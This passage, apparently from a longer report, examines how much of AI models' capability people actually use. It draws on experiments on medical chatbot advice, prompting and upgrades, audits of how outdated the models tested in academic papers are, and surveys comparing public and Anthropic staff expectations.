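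Workplace rules and arrangements probably explain some of the gap between companies, because those companies have access to the same models. Plugins can connect an agent to company data and tools, but employees often need their employer's permission to make these connections. Each week, 21% of active users at the heaviest-using firms use plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms and 95% at OpenAI. In its report on business use, OpenAI (2025) blamed organisations' lack of readiness rather than its own models or tools, though it sells both and so has an interest in that conclusion.

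Rules are less likely to explain differences within a company. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) found that, six months after their firms adopted ChatGPT, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives did. Executives are unlikely to face stricter rules than their juniors, so their work or habits probably account for the difference. In many earlier surveys, however, leaders reported more use than other staff did. This conflict suggests that surveys, the obvious way to find out why people use AI lightly, may be unreliable.

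Distrust hardly shows up in usage records. Someone who distrusts AI enough to avoid it sends no messages, and someone who closes the window because they distrust an answer leaves the same record as someone who is satisfied with it.

Commentators tend to attribute light use of AI to lack of knowledge. Romero thinks the main reason is that people don't know how to fit AI into their existing work, and The Decoder says most users don't know that different models exist. The jump in use of reasoning after GPT-5 fits this explanation, but it could also mean that users knew about the model menu and didn't bother with it.

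Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users gives some evidence that people do not leave AI's capability unused only because they are unaware of it. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than people in their occupations do with Claude, according to Anthropic's records. But the respondents were mostly keen users, and some may do the remaining tasks with other products.

Usage records are weakest at distinguishing people who don't know what to ask from people who don't need more help. Suppose a carpenter asks in one line whether a workshop is deductible, leaving out a relevant letter, and a student types the same line out of curiosity. Both conversations look like light use. Only the carpenter missed out on help, but the record doesn't include the letter that would show this.

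## Do non-specialists get a model's full performance when they try?

Unlike usage records, experiments can show whether people get a model's full performance, because the researchers know the right answer and can also give the model the same problem without a user. In most of these experiments, people do better with AI than without it but worse than the AI does alone.

### How medical advice got lost

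In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults one or two medical scenarios each from a set of ten written by three doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to consult a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

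The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and the same questions, with no user involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using any of the three chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which puts its success rate below half. All four groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and the chatbot users were right less than 44.2% of the time.

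On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when working alone and 69% of the time in conversation with users. The users included one in their final answers less than 35% of the time, so more of the loss occurred after the model had suggested a relevant condition than before.

Some of the early loss came from users leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models made mistakes too. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One chatbot correctly recommended emergency care, and the other told the user to lie down in a dark room.

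The later loss occurred because users had difficulty choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, so users picked out the relevant suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Users' lack of skill does not explain all of this gap. When another language model played the patient, that simulated patient named a relevant condition in 61% of cases. It had the whole scenario but still scored 34 percentage points below the models alone, so holding a conversation may itself reduce accuracy substantially. This gives only a rough split between the effects of conversation and skill, because the simulated patients' results poorly predicted which scenarios real people found hard. The scoring may also have exaggerated the gap. An answer counted as correct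 if it included at least one relevant condition, which favors long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

The gap was much smaller for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient than naming the illness. The models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time, about 12 points more than their users.

### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, when reasoning models had barely appeared. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search among 6,360 people, according to its registry entry. The trial finished in July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared.

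Newer models have little room to improve at naming conditions in these scenarios. They have more room to improve at recommending a course of action, but progress there has been uneven. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement with newer models. The best, o1-mini, was right 78% of the time.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) tested more recent models without human users and found that they judged urgency poorly. A short instruction about the task helped, but GPT-5.5 still missed about 10% of urgent cases and had an unnecessary-care rate of 57%. Gemini Pro's unnecessary-care rate was only 15%, but it missed 64% of cases that needed a professional. Users who don't know whether their chatbot tends to recommend too much care or too little can't correct for it.

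The way a user describes a problem can also make the answer worse. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) summarises a test in which ChatGPT Health advised waiting a day or two for an assessment in more than half of the real emergencies. When the description included family or friends playing down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to shift, mostly towards less urgent care (odds ratio 11.7, interval 3.7 to 36.6).

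*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such tests make a model choose a lettered answer immediately, whereas in real use a chatbot can ask the patient a question and revise its advice after the reply. This is a fair defence of the models, but Bean and colleagues did allow a conversation, and much of the information still went missing.

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask them questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the interview matched the one that doctors finally accepted. A newer model that interviewed its users as well as a doctor does could recover much of what they leave out. It would also need to recommend one course of action clearly, because a user given a list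 of possibilities may choose badly. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between the models' performance and the users'.

### How much of a stronger model's advantage reaches its users

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which compares a strong model with a weak one, suggests that the gap can widen. It used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the MMLU benchmark. In the main study, 650 paid online workers answered some questions alone and others with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model. They earned ten cents for each correct answer.

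On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the small model. People using GPT-4o were only 9 points more accurate than people using the small model when they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points more accurate when they tried the question themselves first. Users therefore got between a fifth and just over a third of the stronger model's advantage. The loss through poor use, called s in the first section, was 16 to 20 points larger with GPT-4o.

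Part of the reason is that people often didn't give the model the question as written, even though they had it in front of them. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern that a benchmark assumes, in which the user enters the question almost word for word and submits the model's answer. Many people asked a related but ambiguous question, such as a mathematics problem missing a key fact. This reduced GPT-4o's accuracy more than the small model's, because GPT-4o would have answered more of the original questions correctly. Users also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the small model made more mistakes for them to catch.

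Chang and colleagues examined questions that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 but a user with GPT-4o got wrong. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. So most of the loss occurred before the model answered, whereas in the medical study more of it occurred afterwards. The type of question may explain this, since a mathematics problem has one answer to copy, while the medical chatbots offered several conditions, most of them wrong.

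The chatbots still helped far more often than they did harm. AI led people who had first tried a question themselves to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Today's best models would get nearly all of these questions right on their own, and they may be better at detecting when a problem is missing a number, but the user would still have to supply it.

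People using a model sometimes do better than the model alone. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), participants answered questions with an assistant that searched a set of documents, and they outperformed the assistant alone whether its model had 3 billion, 8 billion or 70 billion parameters. Participants did significantly worse with the smallest model than with the largest, but the largest gave them no detectable advantage over the middle one. Previous experience with language models also made no detectable difference. Participants could also open the source documents, which made it easier to check an answer or find a missing one.

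### The average over 420 papers

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did as well as someone at the 70th percentile without it. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

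Their 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, gave 0.64 and −0.23. The differences between the two analyses are within the margins of error, so the move to chatbots has not detectably changed the pattern. However, the new analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and publication is slow, so few of them could have used 2026 models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

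Across studies, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Bean and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both recruited such workers, so their studies may overstate the loss for someone with a real illness or tax bill. Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task also did better than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that neither comparison shows cause and effect.

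Practice may also help if people find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed an earlier collection of experiments and found tentative evidence of better results when participants got feedback on outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also got feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. A likely reason is that an explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive, and only feedback teaches people when to distrust it. Ordinary users get very little feedback on most medical and legal questions.

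### Whether prompting skill matters less as models improve

Prompting skill is the ability to write requests, or prompts, that get good work out of a model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the gain from a better model depends on better prompts. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to use either OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, and asked them to reproduce a picture as closely as possible, making at least ten attempts. Software scored how closely each image matched the target.

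The researchers then ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3. Let Q(m, p) be the average quality of the images that model m makes from prompts p. The total gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

Q(new, new) − Q(old, old) = [Q(new, old) − Q(old, old)] + [Q(new, new) − Q(new, old)].

The first bracket, the gain from the better model with unchanged prompts, came to 0.0084 on the similarity scale. The second, the further gain from prompts that people wrote for the new model, came to 0.0079, so each accounted for about half of the total gain. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer and contained more description. Those prompts gave no detectable benefit when the researchers ran them through DALL-E 2, which couldn't use the detail.

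The participants adapted on their own, by trial and error, in a session that typically took 22 minutes, so this finding does not mean that ordinary users lose half the benefit of an upgrade. Users who keep their old prompts, such as a company with a saved template, are the most likely to miss the half that comes from adapting. The whole gain was also small, at 0.19 standard deviations.

In the published version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) added a second experiment, bringing the total to 3,750 people. Participants designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, with no target to match. Better prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain and the model for over 90%. Someone who will accept any good logo can let the model fill in details that someone who wants a particular picture has to describe. The carpenter's tax appeal is more like copying the picture, because it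 has to fit facts that the model can't invent.

Whether automatic prompt rewriting helps also depends on the task. By default, OpenAI's system had GPT-4 rewrite each request before passing it to DALL-E 3. In the copying task, this reduced the gain from the better model by 58%, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. In the logo task, the rewriting slightly improved the results.

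Jahani and colleagues also present a simple theory in which prompting skill matters less as models improve. Let m be the model's ability, u the user's skill and x the effort put into the prompt. The quality of the result is

1 − e^(−mux),

which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. If each unit of effort costs k, a user who stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile ends up with a quality of

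1 − k/(mu).

Suppose that k is 0.1 and that two users have skills of 0.5 and 1. With a model of ability 0.5, they reach 0.6 and 0.8. With a model of ability 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9, so doubling the model's ability halves the gap between them. The copying experiment gave this some support, since weaker performers gained more from DALL-E 3.

But the theory assumes that users can judge how good the result is. They can when the target picture is next to their attempt, but a person asking a chatbot about a headache can't compare its opinion with the correct one, and may stop as soon as an answer sounds plausible. In such tasks, a better model may not narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users.

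Special prompt wording seems to matter less for many newer models. Researchers at the Wharton School tested six models on graduate-level questions and found that telling a model to act as an expert gave no consistent improvement. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Penn Today that people had expected such personas to help, "but it matters less today". In another report, listed in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, the group found that asking a model to think step by step has become less useful. Doing so brought only modest average gains in models without built-in reasoning and made their answers more variable.

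Careful prompting tends to matter less with newer models, but not always. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) tested several standard techniques on programming problems. The techniques made little difference to newer GPT models and sometimes worsened their results, but they often helped newer Qwen models more than older ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models in a series react less to superficial changes in a prompt. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared three generations of models on school arithmetic and reached the conclusion in its title.

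These tests mostly reword a request without changing the facts, but people in the studies by Bean and Chang left facts out. A model that handles clumsy wording well therefore solves only the smaller part of the problem.

The skill that remains may be closer to noticing what a colleague doesn't yet know and explaining it than to knowing the right phrases. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises a study in which Riedl and Weidmann separately estimated how well people solve problems alone and with AI, and found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at theory of mind, which means working out what someone else knows or believes, did better with AI but not alone. David Holtz, one of Jahani's co-authors, told Columbia Business School that prompting is much more like managing people than like writing software.

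### Novices and experts

Early trials in jobs such as customer support found that novices gained the most. One reason may be that AI has a bigger advantage over them than over experienced workers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI on tasks where the AI alone was better than the person alone.

A more recent trial gave 68 medical students difficult cases in rheumatology, which covers joint and autoimmune diseases. According to *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis, and none of those without one did.

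This is a far better result than the public got in the Oxford study, although both groups lacked specialist knowledge. The students were typically in their eighth semester, and almost all had used language models before. They probably knew which findings to report and which diagnoses were plausible. The diseases were also rarer than the common conditions in the Oxford scenarios, so the students had more to gain.

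Subject experts do not always get a model's full performance either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

METR's trials with programmers show how quickly results about experts can go out of date. In the trial mentioned earlier, which ran from February to June 2025, AI slowed developers down by 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial that August with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. As before, the developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI.

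METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

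METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers. That seems likely, but the conclusion depends more on interviews and the reasons people gave for not taking part than on the measured times. Experts with the newest tools may gain much more, as Kwa estimated for Anthropic's researchers, though others at METR disagree.

None of these trials shows whether novices or experts get closer to a model's full performance. Novices can gain more just because they start lower, and an expert who gains less may still finish with better work.

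### Tasks that a non-specialist can do well

Non-specialists are most likely to get a model's full performance when they can judge the result themselves. In the picture-copying experiment, people without special training saw what was wrong with each image and improved their next request. The same should hold for a recipe, a holiday plan or a small program whose behaviour the user can see. Users can try again with little effort, and each attempt gives them feedback that they don't get with most medical questions.

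People can feel confident in a model's answer without being able to judge it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all of them favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when doctors had rated them more accurate and complete. The study was very small, but its results are consistent with those of the Oxford study, where participants chose almost at random among suggestions.

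A non-specialist who can't judge the work can also succeed if the model can complete the task without guidance. The model needs to have or be able to find all the relevant information, and its answer has to be reliable. The "model alone" results in these experiments are a fair estimate of what a user would get under those conditions. Someone who wants a contract summarised can provide all the information by uploading the whole contract, but a patient can't easily do the same, because only they experience their symptoms and they have to decide which ones to mention.

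The carpenter has an advantage over the patient because the letter, tax returns and receipts are all documents, and the carpenter can hand them over without knowing which details matter. A photograph of the letter could help more than a carefully worded question about it. The carpenter can also check some of the draft appeal, such as the amounts, the dates and the description of the workshop.

The legal argument is harder to check. The carpenter could ask the model to quote the rule it relies on and then look it up, much as the people with the document assistant could open the source. This would catch an invented rule but not a poor choice between two real ones. Whether to appeal is even harder to judge, because it depends on how officials treat similar cases. The carpenter might wait months for a decision and still not know whether a different argument would have done better.

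## How out of date are common judgements of what AI can do?

People rarely ask AI to do what they think it can't, so outdated beliefs can leave capability unused even when people already have the right product on their phones. A carpenter, for example, has to believe that a chatbot can help with a tax dispute before uploading the letter. Academic research gives a badly dated picture because the typical evaluation describes a model that is already about a year behind the frontier when the evaluation is published. The public's beliefs are harder to judge. Some people seem to base their views on old or weak versions of AI, but in a large survey in August 2026, Americans rated current AI much as Anthropic's staff did.

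### The models that researchers test

The most detailed audit of the research is *Frontier Lag*, which Gringras and Salahshoor posted in May 2026 and revised in September. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models in general or a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. From 112,303 records, they kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosis or legal reasoning, and reported a numerical result. They used a language model to extract the details from the abstracts, and two people coded a sample by hand as a check.

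For each paper, they took the strongest model tested and compared its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with that of the best public model on the same day:

gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the strongest model tested.

About 17% of papers tested the best model available and so have a gap of zero. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which one could be calculated. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the typical paper tested a model roughly ten months behind the best one available.

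The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, so the tested models improved at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.6 points for papers published in 2023, 2.2 for 2024 and 14.0 from 2025 onwards. The dip probably reflects the year after GPT-4, when the top score hardly moved and researchers could therefore catch up. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite a separate study of 11,628 publications on language models in medicine, which found a widening lag, measured by the age of the newest model each publication named.

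In early 2026, the most common main model in new papers was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Readers can easily miss this because 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Only 21% of the full texts on reasoning models state whether reasoning was switched on. A doctor who reads that language models fail at a type of diagnosis may be learning about a two-year-old model that answered without reasoning.

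The use of old models doesn't seem to explain why some papers are more negative than others. The gap was 0.3 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones, which is well within the margin of error.

### Slow publication or weak models

Researchers might test a good model and then wait a long time for a journal to publish the results, or they might choose an old or cheap model to test. The audit tries to exclude publication delay by measuring the gap on the day of the test. If the test dates were right, the whole 10.45-point gap would come from the models that researchers chose or could afford. According to a summary by PulseAugur, the May version attributed a substantial part of its gap to older or less capable models.

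But Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess most of the test dates, because only 746 of the 12,668 papers gave a usable one. For the rest, they assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the real delay was longer, they compared the model with rivals that didn't exist at the time of the test, and counted slow publication as a poor choice of model. The September version says that the gap can't be divided between slow publication and choice of model.

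They also recalculated the median under other assumptions, and it changed a great deal.

| Assumption | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Tests took place 180 days before publication (main result) | 10.45 |
| Tests took place on publication day | 14.84 |
| Tests took place 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| A different delay for each field, from 97 to 231 days | 10.45 |
| Only papers that state their test date | 3.52 |
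| Leaving out papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| Treating unversioned "ChatGPT" as the best OpenAI model it then offered | 2.21 |

An average delay of 180 days is plausible, but some papers take far longer. In Times Higher Education, academics who study students' use of AI discuss a two-year gap between collecting data and publishing. The medical experiment in the last section used data from 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2026. But more than 5,000 of the papers tested a model that was less than a year old when they came out, so the delay isn't always a full year.

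The low figure for papers with stated dates looks like strong evidence that the main result is too high, but part of the difference may come from which papers those are. The researchers could find stated dates only in papers whose full text they had, and these were disproportionately from 2023 and 2024. The median gap for 2024 was small under any interpretation.

A more serious weakness is that the audit assigns GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to the many papers with no identified version of ChatGPT. Gringras and Salahshoor found 189 such papers whose full text did name the model. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Assuming that everyone used the best model in ChatGPT would also be wrong, because researchers often named an older one. Leaving out the papers with no identified version seems fairest, and it lowers the median to about 7.5 points.

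Choice of model clearly explains some of what remains. In about a fifth of the papers that never mention ChatGPT without giving a version, the researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was apparently already available and the two had been released within 90 days of each other. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o are one such pair. Cost may explain many of these choices, but the audit did not measure it.

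The cause of the gap hardly matters to a reader who wants to know what AI can do now. The relevant figure is the gap on publication day, which is 14.84 points, or about 14 months of progress at the frontier's average pace. This figure barely depends on the guessed test dates, but it does depend on how "ChatGPT" is interpreted, so the gap may be closer to a year. It keeps growing after publication for as long as people cite the paper.

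### One index for every field

The audit applies the same index, the ECI, to medicine, law, education and programming. A model 10 points lower on the ECI might be just as good at answering patients' questions, and the index would not show it. The index could also score specialised models unfairly low, but that matters less here because only 11 of the 12,668 papers had a coding specialist as their main model and none had a model adapted for medicine, law or teaching.

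Gringras and Salahshoor repeated the analysis with two other general scales, and the gap was positive and growing on both. One was Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The median gap there was 94 Elo points. By the usual formula, people would prefer the stronger model's answer with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−94/400)) ≈ 0.63.

So the typical tested model would still have won more than a third of its comparisons with the best model at the time. That sounds much less damning than "ten months behind", but both figures describe the same papers.

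Neither alternative solves the basic problem, because both are also general scales. The researchers planned comparisons specific to each type of task but did not report any. Their audit therefore shows that the tested models were old, not that the conclusions were wrong. Some probably were wrong, especially those about mathematics and programming, where models have improved fastest. Others may still hold. For example, in the test of 16 ChatGPT models described in the last section, newer models gave no better advice overall about when to seek medical care.

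### Judging AI by an old free version

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, suggested why people disagree so much about AI. He thought many had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and let it shape their views too much. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that he contrasted them with people who use the latest models in tools such as Codex and Claude Code for professional programming, mathematics and research, and said the two groups were talking past each other.

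Karpathy's example was ChatGPT's voice mode, which people mocked online for fumbling simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than the rest of ChatGPT. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the end of its training data. Most people would expect the voice version to be the smartest, so they had no reason to suspect that the rest of ChatGPT was more capable.

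A belief formed this way can be out of date by more than the time since the person last tried the product, because the version they used may already have been behind the frontier. Someone who gave up on free ChatGPT in May 2026 had been using a default model that was 13 months behind. If they haven't looked since, their impression will be 20 months out of date by December.

Karpathy also stressed that progress over the previous year had been greatest in technical fields. Someone who asks for recipes and travel tips may therefore see little of it even with the best model, and so keep an outdated view of what AI can do for a programmer.

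### What surveys show

If old free versions shaped most people's views, the public should rate today's AI much lower than experts do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this, because it compares answers to mostly the same questions from US adults and from staff at Anthropic, which employs researchers on the study. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August, and 1,334 staff answered an internal poll, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

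The survey asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The two groups gave similar answers about what current systems can do. For example, TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought a current system could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would.

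Anthropic's staff and US adults disagreed sharply about the future. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of adults thought AI would never manage it, while no more than 2% of staff did. The staff have a financial interest in high expectations, which is a reason to discount their forecasts but also makes the two groups' agreement about the present more surprising.

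This result counts against a broad version of Karpathy's claim, that the public as a whole underrates current AI. So does an earlier survey by Anthropic, which polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, including people who don't use AI. About three-quarters of them rated AI as at least as good as humans at research, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Some may have taken "research" to mean looking things up, which is much easier than running a study.

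But the surveys are consistent with a narrower version of the claim. Two groups can give the same average answer even if many people in one of them are badly wrong, as long as those who underrate AI roughly offset those who overrate it. Karpathy was describing the people he saw arguing online, who may be unusual. A better test would ask people which model they last used and when, then compare their judgements of AI with what current models can do.

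The August survey also found one large difference in views of current AI. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Both groups may agree that AI can draft a report, while only one has seen it produce a draft that needs little correction. This is close to what Karpathy described. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, says the researchers also attribute the disagreement to different experience of AI's capabilities.

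Better access to models explains only part of that difference in experience. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and one of the researchers, estimates that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in its use of AI, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report. Anthropic's unreleased models were typically only six weeks to four months ahead of public ones. If McCrory's estimate is roughly right, most of the company's lead comes from how its staff use AI.

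Among the public, too, people with more experience of AI tend to expect more from it. Of Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to manage at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who had never used it. Using AI may have raised their expectations, or people who expect a lot from AI may be more willing to try it. Opinions can also change quickly. In a September Morning Consult survey of 7,613 adults, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up 5 points in a month.

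A low estimate of what AI can do isn't always out of date. In Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, the share of their own work that people thought AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower among those with at least 15 years' experience than among those in their first year (The New Indian Express, *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most*). The experienced workers may have harder jobs, or they may be better at noticing mistakes.

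### Expecting too much

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model with a few spectacular results is good at everything. A person who could reorganise a large program in an hour would know to take the car to the car wash, but an AI model's ability at either task is not a reliable guide to its ability at the other. Karpathy's point was that the failures in the videos and the successes in Codex were both real, but involved different products and different kinds of task.

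People make this mistake with benchmarks when they treat a score in one field as a measure of general competence. For example, a model's long time horizon on software tasks is a poor guide to how well it can operate a computer by sight. Academic papers can mislead in the same direction when they draw a conclusion about "AI" from a successful test of one model. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the odds of an abstract generalising this way rose by 23% with each year of publication.

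Suppose a carpenter has thirty days to appeal a decision by the tax office. If they remember a chatbot inventing a tax rule in 2024, they may pay an accountant for work that a current model could have done, or miss the deadline. Trying a current model on the tax office's letter would correct that belief within minutes. If they have instead read about AI solving hard mathematical problems, they may send an appeal the model drafted without looking up the rule it cites, and might not discover a mistake until the tax office replies.

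## Is the unused capability real, and does faster progress enlarge it?

Unused capability is real only if the people who leave it unused would benefit from using it. A carpenter with a disputed tax bill probably would, while someone who asks a chatbot for recipes may already have all the help they want. Ethan Mollick and OpenAI think there is a lot of unused capability. Sceptics reply that chatbots are the wrong product for most people, that the models' work still needs too much correction, or that companies can't put it to use. Faster progress enlarges the gap between the frontier and other users unless the time they lag behind shrinks in proportion, but the gap on any fixed task eventually closes.

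### What Mollick and OpenAI argue

Mollick's evidence comes mostly from his own projects. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he describes asking GPT-6 Astra to turn *Zork*, a 1977 text adventure, into a 3D action game. He also had Claude Fable 5.1 reconstruct the library of the Italian writer Umberto Eco. The model couldn't find a floor plan, so it worked from videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues, and placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots. Mollick estimates that each project would have taken people weeks.

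Even he didn't know that Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it used Blender to make a trailer for his book. If someone who constantly experiments with AI can miss that ability, ordinary users have probably missed many more.

But these projects show what a model can do, not that people are worse off without it. They also depended on Mollick, who chose them, knew *Zork* and Eco well enough to see mistakes, rejected a joke and asked for second versions. He says that current models can reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed", and he attributes the overhang to people who don't bring their own knowledge, taste and initiative to AI. If he is right, someone without the relevant knowledge can't use the untapped capability just by opening the app.

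As evidence of unused capability, OpenAI points out that heavy subscribers use seven times as much reasoning as typical subscribers. The jump in reasoning use after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically is stronger evidence, but neither figure measures how much people's answers improved.

### Light use and the wrong product

In *How will OpenAI compete?*, technology analyst Benedict Evans takes light use as a sign that chatbots still lack a clear purpose. He notes that only 5% of ChatGPT users pay and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. He suspects that OpenAI talks about a capability gap to avoid admitting that it lacks "product-market fit", meaning a product that many people clearly want.

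A thousand messages a year is fewer than three a day, which is modest for a product its makers promote as a new way to use computers. But someone who sent 900 messages could have used ChatGPT every day, so Evans goes too far when he concludes that these users turn to it only a couple of times a week.

OpenAI hopes that advertising will pay for stronger models on the free plan and that people will then use ChatGPT more. Evans doubts this, because a better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to ask it this week. That person may not know where to start with a blank text box, or may need something other than a chatbot. He compares chatbots to web browsers, which were also hard to tell apart, and notes that companies other than the browser makers created the products that mattered.

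This is a stronger objection to OpenAI's remedy than to the existence of unused capability. Suppose a tax website asks the carpenter for the letter and the receipts, then drafts a good appeal with the same model that ChatGPT uses. The model already had the capability, but ChatGPT's blank text box was a poor way to deliver it. Anthropic's finding that people delegate more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat, even with the same class of model, supports Evans on this point.

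His picture of shallow use may also be out of date. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five US workers now uses AI for work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. Neither figure shows whether better models or better products caused the change.

### Work that is almost good enough

People may also leave a model unused because they would have to redo too much of its work. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own jobs, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee, but only one attempt per task and no human help.

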